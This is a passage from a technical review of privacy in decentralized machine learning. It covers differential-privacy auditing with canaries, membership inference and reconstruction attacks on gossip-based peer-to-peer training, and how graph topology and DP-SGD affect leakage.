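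An audit has to allow for sampling error in the measured rates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces each rate with the less favourable end of its confidence interval. It also fixes the attack's threshold on separate data, because choosing the best threshold on the test results would inflate the bound. The *canaries* in the title are records planted in the training data to be easy to detect, such as an image with the wrong label.

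Sampling error limits which values of ε an audit can test. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and the attack is right every time. At 95% confidence, the FPR could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit can show only that ε is at least 5.8. Showing that ε is at least 25 would take more than 200 billion models of each kind.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reduces the number of observations an audit needs by assuming that the algorithm's privacy loss is Gaussian. The auditor estimates the Gaussian parameter μ from the error rates and converts it to ε. About 5,000 observations were enough for strong bounds this way, whereas the direct method needed more than 100 million to come close to the stated ε.

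Another approach uses a single training run with many canaries, each included with probability one half. The auditor then guesses which ones were in the data. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to compute a lower bound on ε from the numbers of total and correct guesses, and how to design canaries that make the bound tighter. If δ = 0 and 90 of 100 guesses are correct, ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. Auditing with one run takes much less compute but can give looser bounds.

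For centralized DP-SGD, audits often come close to the theoretical limit. Modi and colleagues report that audits have found lower bounds within about 30% of the proven ε under several assumptions about what the attacker can see. Hiding the intermediate models doesn't always prevent such close bounds. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) obtains stronger bounds when only the final model is visible by letting the adversary choose the canary's gradients directly. These results suggest that the guarantee isn't generally far too pessimistic for the worst possible record, but they don't mean that an ordinary photograph is equally exposed.

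### Attacks that use every round

Peers can't hide their intermediate models from their neighbours. Bai and colleagues describe attacks on federated learning that use this kind of access, examining either the updates themselves or how a model's outputs on a record change over time. Tomassen's attack uses only the final round, which leaves out most of what a neighbour receives.

The difference can be large under DP-SGD. In the earlier example, a peer makes 100 steps on its full dataset with σ = 10. An adversary who recovers each noised gradient, and who knows the other records and the direction of a canary's gradient, can measure how far each noised gradient points in that direction. If the canary's gradient has length C, it shifts each measurement by C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 10C, so one measurement gives an AUC of only 0.53. Over 100 steps, the shifts add up to 100C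 and the noise in the sum also has a standard deviation of 100C. This raises the AUC to 0.76, equal to the limit for μ = 1.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) builds an audit on this idea by adding up the canary measurements from the whole training run and treating the sum as Gaussian. In experiments, this audit was more effective than earlier one-run methods. On a decentralized network, the full attack usually requires all the target peer's neighbours to collude, although on a complete graph any other peer could run it alone.

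Likelihood-ratio attacks such as LiRA are harder to adapt to decentralized learning, because training a shadow model the way a peer was trained requires reproducing that peer's exchanges with all the other peers. Tomassen lists LiRA among the stronger attacks that future work should test.

Touat and colleagues tested a canary attack on decentralized networks without noise. They changed the labels of selected training images, spread these canaries evenly over all the peers, and attacked each peer's model as training progressed. In rings and other networks with two neighbours per peer, the attack found up to 100% of the canaries at a 1% false positive rate. They used 600 canaries on the image datasets and 1,500 on a dataset of customer purchases.

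That experiment didn't use DP-SGD, so it can't test a privacy budget. The 2023 audit by Bayrooti and colleagues used DP-SGD, but its attacker saw only the final model. An experiment with canaries, DP-SGD and an attacker who stores every message would be a much stronger test of private decentralized training.

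## Can the choice of graph make membership inference harder?

The choice of graph can make simple membership inference attacks less successful. In simulations, networks leaked less when each peer had more neighbours or when its neighbours kept changing. But those attacks used only one model at a time. An attacker who combines messages can undo much of the averaging between peers, so a graph that mixes models well doesn't replace noise. Researchers also disagree about whether removing the central server improves privacy at all, largely because they compare different attackers.

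### Does removing the server reduce leakage?

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that the choice of graph doesn't make membership inference harder. In their experiments, peers trained image classifiers by gossip averaging, each taking one step on a batch of 256 records per round. The main graphs were a torus of 36 peers, random regular graphs and a social network of 32 people. In the basic attack, a single peer follows the protocol and uses only what its neighbours send.

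A participant in centralized federated learning sees only the average of all the updates, whereas a peer in decentralized learning sees each neighbour's model separately. That model reflects the neighbour's own data more than anyone else's. In a chain where each peer gives equal weight to every model it holds, the peer at the end takes in its neighbour's update with a weight of 1/2 and an update from four hops away with a weight of 1/54. Membership inference therefore worked better against the peers' models than against a global model with the same gap between training and test accuracy. The difference disappeared once the peers' models agreed.

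Denser graphs reduced this leakage in networks of 36 peers with between 3 and 24 neighbours each. But an attacker with more neighbours also receives more models. It can average the models from its other neighbours and subtract the result from the victim's model to roughly isolate the victim's contribution. This worked best when the models had nearly converged. If the attacker is linked to all of the victim's other neighbours, it can calculate exactly which average the victim started from, recover the victim's gradient and reconstruct training images as well as a server could.

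How often a neighbour of the victim is also linked to all the victim's other neighbours depends on who chooses the links. In a random graph of 150 peers with five neighbours each, the chance for a given neighbour is about one in 19 million. On a ring of more than three peers, it never happens. An attacker that can choose its own links can arrange it, and Pasquini and colleagues assume that peers can choose their links.

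A dishonest peer can also send false models. Suppose a victim averages its own value of 4, an honest neighbour's 8 and whatever the attacker sends. An attacker who wants the result to be 1 sends −9, because (4 + 8 − 9)/3 = 1. In the same way, the attacker can give the victim a model designed to make its next gradient reveal more. The local DP guarantee still holds, since it covers gradients computed at any model, including one the attacker chose. Network DP guarantees don't cover this attack because they depend on peers following the protocol.

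Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, using a different training method. In their method, peers use ADMM or PDMM, two algorithms that split one optimization problem among many peers and use extra variables on each link to make the peers agree. Neighbours exchange random starting values for these variables over encrypted channels. Later messages contain only changes to the variables, so an eavesdropper never learns the values themselves.

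This effectively adds a secret constant to each peer's gradient. If the constant is 30 and the gradients in two rounds are 4 and 6, the adversary can work out 34 and 36, so it learns that the gradient rose by 2 but not what either gradient was. It also learns the sum of the gradients in each connected group of honest peers. Yu and colleagues prove that this information never reveals more about a peer's data than the gradients themselves would. In their centralized baseline, the adversary sees every participant's gradient.

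In tests with neural networks, both image reconstruction and membership inference were less successful than in that baseline. This privacy advantage shrank as more peers colluded and vanished when only one honest peer was left. There was no advantage for logistic regression, where the change in a gradient can reveal a peer's record exactly if the peer holds only one. An attacker can also recover earlier gradients by summing the changes backwards from the end of training, if the model eventually fits a peer's records so well that the gradient is almost zero.

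Touat and colleagues cite another study, by Ji and colleagues, that also uses information theory and finds that centralized federated learning is more exposed than decentralized learning. The study considers only fixed graphs, synchronous rounds and identically distributed data.

| | Pasquini and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Gossip averaging | ADMM or PDMM with secret starting values |
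| Attacker in the network | One peer | Colluding peers who can also read every link |
| Attacker's view in centralized training | Only the average, or every update if the attacker is the server | Every participant's gradient |
| Graphs | Torus, random regular, social network | Random geometric (nearby peers are linked) |
| Which leaks more | Decentralized learning, compared with what a participant sees | Centralized federated learning |

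The two results are compatible. With a server and 50 participants, the server sees all 50 updates and the participants see only averages. In a network of 50 peers with five neighbours each, nobody receives all the updates directly, but every peer sees five of them. Removing the server therefore protects participants from it and exposes them to one another, which leaves anyone who trusts the server but not the other participants worse off.

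Secure aggregation would also change the comparison made by Yu and colleagues. If the centralized participants used it, the adversary would see only the honest participants' total in each round. The decentralized method would then reveal more, because it leaks the changes in each peer's gradient as well as that total.

### Recovering data from several hops away

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, showed that an attacker can reconstruct data from peers it never exchanges messages with, although peers sometimes assume that only their direct neighbours can learn much about their data. The attacker follows the protocol but knows the graph and the gossip matrix, so it can treat every message it receives as an equation.

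Suppose four peers, A, B, C and D, are connected in a line and hold the values 12, 3, 6 and 0. They average these values repeatedly without adding noise. The Metropolis–Hastings rule gives every link a weight of 1/3. D is the attacker and receives messages only from C.

| Message from C | What it contains | What D works out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | C | C = 6 |
| 3 | (B + C + D)/3 | B = 9 − 6 − 0 = 3 |
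| 4 | (A + 2B + 3C + 3D)/9 | A = 36 − 6 − 18 − 0 = 12 |

After three messages, D knows the value of a peer three hops away. Before any messages are sent, the attacker can determine which peers' values it will be able to reconstruct, because this depends only on the gossip matrix, its position and the number of rounds. In one example from the paper, two colluding attackers in a network of 12 peers recover eight of the other ten values after three rounds, although only four of those eight peers are their neighbours.

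Training is harder to attack because each round introduces new gradients, so there are always more unknowns than equations. El Mrini and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that a peer's gradients stay similar from round to round. They then use existing methods to reconstruct data from the recovered gradients. In their experiments on real and synthetic graphs, a single attacker could often reconstruct data from many peers, some many hops away. Success depended on the graph, the attacker's position and the learning rate.

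Hiding individual messages with secure aggregation doesn't necessarily prevent this, because each sum of neighbours' models still gives the attacker an equation. In a simple example from Pasquini and colleagues, one attacking peer obtains the sum for peers B, C and D and another obtains the sum for C and D, so together they can subtract to get B's model. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2025) also warn in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* that a sequence of private sums may allow reconstruction.

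The equations in the example have an exact solution because nobody adds noise. DP-SGD adds fresh noise to each new gradient, and the attacker can't fully subtract it. The matrix accounting described earlier measures how much protection remains.

### A simulation with 150 peers

Touat and colleagues studied in more detail how the graph affects membership inference. They simulated 150 peers, or 60 for CIFAR-100, in random regular graphs where each peer had 2, 5, 10 or 25 neighbours. Peers had no common clock, and each woke up about once per round.

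| Dataset | Model parameters | Records per peer, at most | Per class, at most | Local passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 124,000 | 333 | 33 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2 million | 833 | 8 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 124,000 | 400 | 40 | 3 |
| Purchase100 | 1.3 million | 1,052 | 11 | 10 |

The record counts are the size of the training set divided by the number of peers. They are upper limits because the attack's held-out records come from the same set. Purchase100 contains customers' purchase histories, sorted into 100 types of buyer.

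The attacker is an observer who regularly obtains every peer's current model. It gives each record a score called *modified prediction entropy*:

−(1 − p) ln p − Σ q ln(1 − q)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, and the sum runs over the probabilities q of the other classes. With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 scores 0.02, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 4.1. Ordinary entropy is the same in both cases because it does not depend on which class is correct. The attack flags records with low scores as members.

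The observer also chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the victim's own records, which a real attacker couldn't do, so the attack looks somewhat better than it is. With 100 members and 100 non-members, choosing the best threshold afterwards would raise the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to about 54%. The measured accuracy is an upper limit for attacks that use this score with a single threshold, but not for attacks that use shadow models or compare several rounds.

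### Merging models before training

In the basic gossip protocol, a peer that wakes up sends its model to one random neighbour. The recipient immediately averages that model with its own, giving each a weight of 1/2, and then trains on its local data.

Touat and colleagues propose *send-all-merge-once*, or SAMO. A peer stores the models it receives until it next wakes up. It then averages them with its own model, trains once and sends the result to all its neighbours. With five neighbours, a peer's old model typically has a weight of 1/6 in the new average instead of 1/2, so less of what the old model memorized remains. Peers train about equally often in both protocols, but SAMO sends five times as many models.

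The table compares SAMO with the basic protocol, then SAMO on fixed graphs with SAMO on changing graphs. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four datasets, measured when the models' test accuracy was highest.

| Protocol and graph | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gossip, 5 neighbours | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
| SAMO, 5 neighbours | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |
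| SAMO, 2 fixed neighbours | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| SAMO, 2 changing neighbours | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

SAMO raised test accuracy by about six percentage points at both ends of the range, but it lowered attack accuracy by only about one point and hardly changed TPR. The paper's comparison at equal test accuracy is more favourable to SAMO, because a peer that uses it can stop training earlier, before its model has memorized as much.

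### Changing neighbours during training

Peers make the graph dynamic by swapping places with random neighbours when they wake up. Suppose part of a ring runs A, B, C, D. If B swaps with C, the order becomes A, C, B, D, and B's neighbours change from A and C to C and D.

With two neighbours per peer, the changing graph gave a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage on all four datasets. The biggest difference was in worst-case TPR at 1% FPR, which fell from 91.8% to 20.3%. On CIFAR-10, adding neighbours also improved accuracy and privacy, and reduced the advantage of a changing graph. A changing graph with 10 neighbours per peer did almost as well as a fixed graph with 25, and peers sent only 40% as many models.

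Touat and colleagues explain these results by faster mixing. Their analysis leaves out training and assumes that all peers trade places at random in every round. If a fixed graph gives equal weight to all models, the pattern of disagreement between models that shrinks most slowly is multiplied each round by the mixing matrix's largest eigenvalue below 1. If the peers are reshuffled every round, disagreement has no fixed pattern and is typically multiplied by √((n/(k+1) − 1)/(n − 1)), where n is the number of peers (here 150) and k the number of neighbours.

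| Neighbours | Disagreement left after one round, fixed graph | Disagreement left after one round, fully reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.9994 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The values for fixed graphs with 5, 10 and 25 neighbours are limits for large networks. On the fixed ring, the disagreement that shrinks slowest takes almost 1,200 rounds to halve, and most of the experiments run for 250. By this measure, a reshuffled graph with five neighbours mixes about as well as a fixed one with 25.

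The actual protocol reshuffles far less. A peer takes part in about two swaps per round, and each moves it one place along the ring, so after 100 rounds it is typically only about 14 places from where it started. A random graph in which all 150 peers have two neighbours also forms a single ring only about 15% of the time. Otherwise it consists of several rings, and swaps never move a peer between them. The analysis therefore exaggerates the effect when each peer has two neighbours. It is more realistic for denser graphs, where a few swaps can take a peer almost anywhere in the network.

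Changing neighbours also gave weaker protection to the most exposed records. In the canary test, where peers trained on deliberately mislabelled records, it lowered the highest TPR only marginally on most datasets, but very substantially on Purchase100.

Changing neighbours also affects who can attack. On a fixed ring, the same two peers receive all of a peer's messages over 250 rounds. If all peers were reshuffled every round, each other peer would be its neighbour in only about three rounds on average, but about 97% of them would be its neighbour at least once. This could reduce what any one peer learns over the whole run. But many more peers would see the model directly, and Pasquini and colleagues note that their membership inference attacks need only one round. El Mrini and colleagues likewise warn that changing graphs might expose more peers to reconstruction, because attackers who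 know each round's gossip matrix gain more direct neighbours over time.

### Uneven data and early overfitting

Leakage rose when peers held different kinds of data. On Purchase100 with two neighbours per peer, Touat and colleagues divided the classes among peers more and more unevenly. The highest test accuracy fell from 77.4% with identically distributed data to 52.4% with the most uneven split, and the attack became considerably more accurate throughout training. Changing neighbours helped at every level of unevenness but never fully offset the effect of the uneven split.

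Touat and colleagues suggest that the shared model moves towards the overall mix of classes, so each peer's local training changes it more and reveals more. Part of the increase could also come from the test itself. If the non-members had a different mix of classes from the victim's records, the attack could succeed partly by telling classes apart.

The timing of overfitting mattered too. The usual measure of overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones. On Purchase100, models with the same gap could differ greatly in how vulnerable they were. The gap typically peaked early in training, and leakage stayed high even after it narrowed. Touat and colleagues conclude that early overfitting determines how vulnerable a model later becomes, and suggest regularization, adjusting the learning rate during training or delaying aggregation.

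This complicates Pasquini and colleagues' comparison of decentralized and centralized models with equal gaps, because the model that overfitted more at the start may leak more. They also found that taking two or three local steps per round instead of one increased leakage. Peers in the larger simulation made three to ten full passes over their data before sending a model, which gave them much more opportunity to memorize the data.

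### DP-SGD on a changing graph

Touat and colleagues then added DP-SGD and compared fixed and changing graphs at several values of ε, using Purchase100, 150 peers, SAMO and δ = 10⁻⁵. The changing graph gave a better trade-off between test accuracy and attack success. Models trained on the changing graph at ε = 50 had much higher test accuracy and lower attack success than those trained on the fixed graph at ε = 25. The paper plots these results and doesn't state how many neighbours each peer had.

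The changing graph and the larger ε used with it both contributed to the gain in accuracy. If the privacy loss is approximately Gaussian, ε = 25 corresponds to a μ of about 4.1 and ε = 50 to about 6.7. For the same number of steps, the peers on the changing graph therefore added roughly 40% less noise, which would improve accuracy on any graph. The lower attack success is more surprising, because less noise should make the attack easier.

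However, this doesn't make ε = 50 a stronger guarantee than ε = 25. The adversary in local DP can subtract the average a peer started from and recover the peer's noised local update. This works equally well on a ring, an expander or a graph that changes every round, provided the adversary knows which peer sent each model to whom.

The observer in the experiment has every peer's model but scores each one separately, so it never makes this subtraction. The experiment therefore shows that faster mixing weakens one particular attack, but not whether it would weaken an attack that uses the whole record of messages. The formal limits are too loose to rule out that such an attack would succeed, because they allow an accuracy of about 98% at ε = 25 and over 99.9% at ε = 50.

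Touat and colleagues suggest that a changing graph might let peers relax their privacy budgets. That would be risky because it would weaken the guarantee on the evidence of one failed attack. Peers could instead use the changing graph's better accuracy to choose a smaller ε. If a changing graph at ε = 10 were as accurate as a fixed one at ε = 25, switching to it would strengthen the guarantee against every attacker without reducing accuracy.

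### Why the graph hardly mattered in the Delft test

In Tomassen's undefended networks, the attack's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on every graph. This seems to contradict the larger simulation, where the graph had a strong effect, but there are several possible reasons for the difference.

The attacks are too similar to explain much of the difference. Both compare a simple score with a threshold, and both target models that a peer has just trained on its own data. In SAMO, each peer averages before it trains, so the model the observer obtains always includes the latest local training.

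The way the results are reported explains more. AUC changes little when an attack is already very successful. If members' and non-members' scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.99 would correspond to an accuracy of 95% and a TPR at 1% FPR of 83%, and an AUC of 0.97 would correspond to 91% and 63%. The ring had an AUC of 0.99 and the complete graph 0.97, so the graph may have made a real difference to the records that are easiest to identify. The corresponding accuracies of 95% and 91% are also close to the highest ones Touat and colleagues found. Their wider ranges include datasets on which the attack was much less successful.

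Another likely reason is the small amount of local data. Tomassen's peers had about four images per class, compared with up to 33 for CIFAR-10 in the larger simulation and up to about 14 for CIFAR-100 in the 36-peer networks of Pasquini and colleagues. The thesis lists small local samples among its limitations.

Overfitting during the latest local training would also make the graph less important. On a complete graph with full averaging, all peers start each round from the same model, in which each peer's previous model has a weight of only 1%. An AUC of 0.97 after local training must then come from what the peer's model has just memorized or from what the shared model retains about all peers' data. A better graph can't remove either of these, because it only dilutes what remains in a peer's own model from earlier rounds.

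The averaging rule could have a similar effect. Tomassen's version includes a parameter that controls how far a peer's model moves towards those of its neighbours. If it moves only a little, the peer keeps more of its own model on any graph, and extra neighbours make less difference. Attacking each model just after averaging and again just after local training would show how much of the leakage the graph can influence.
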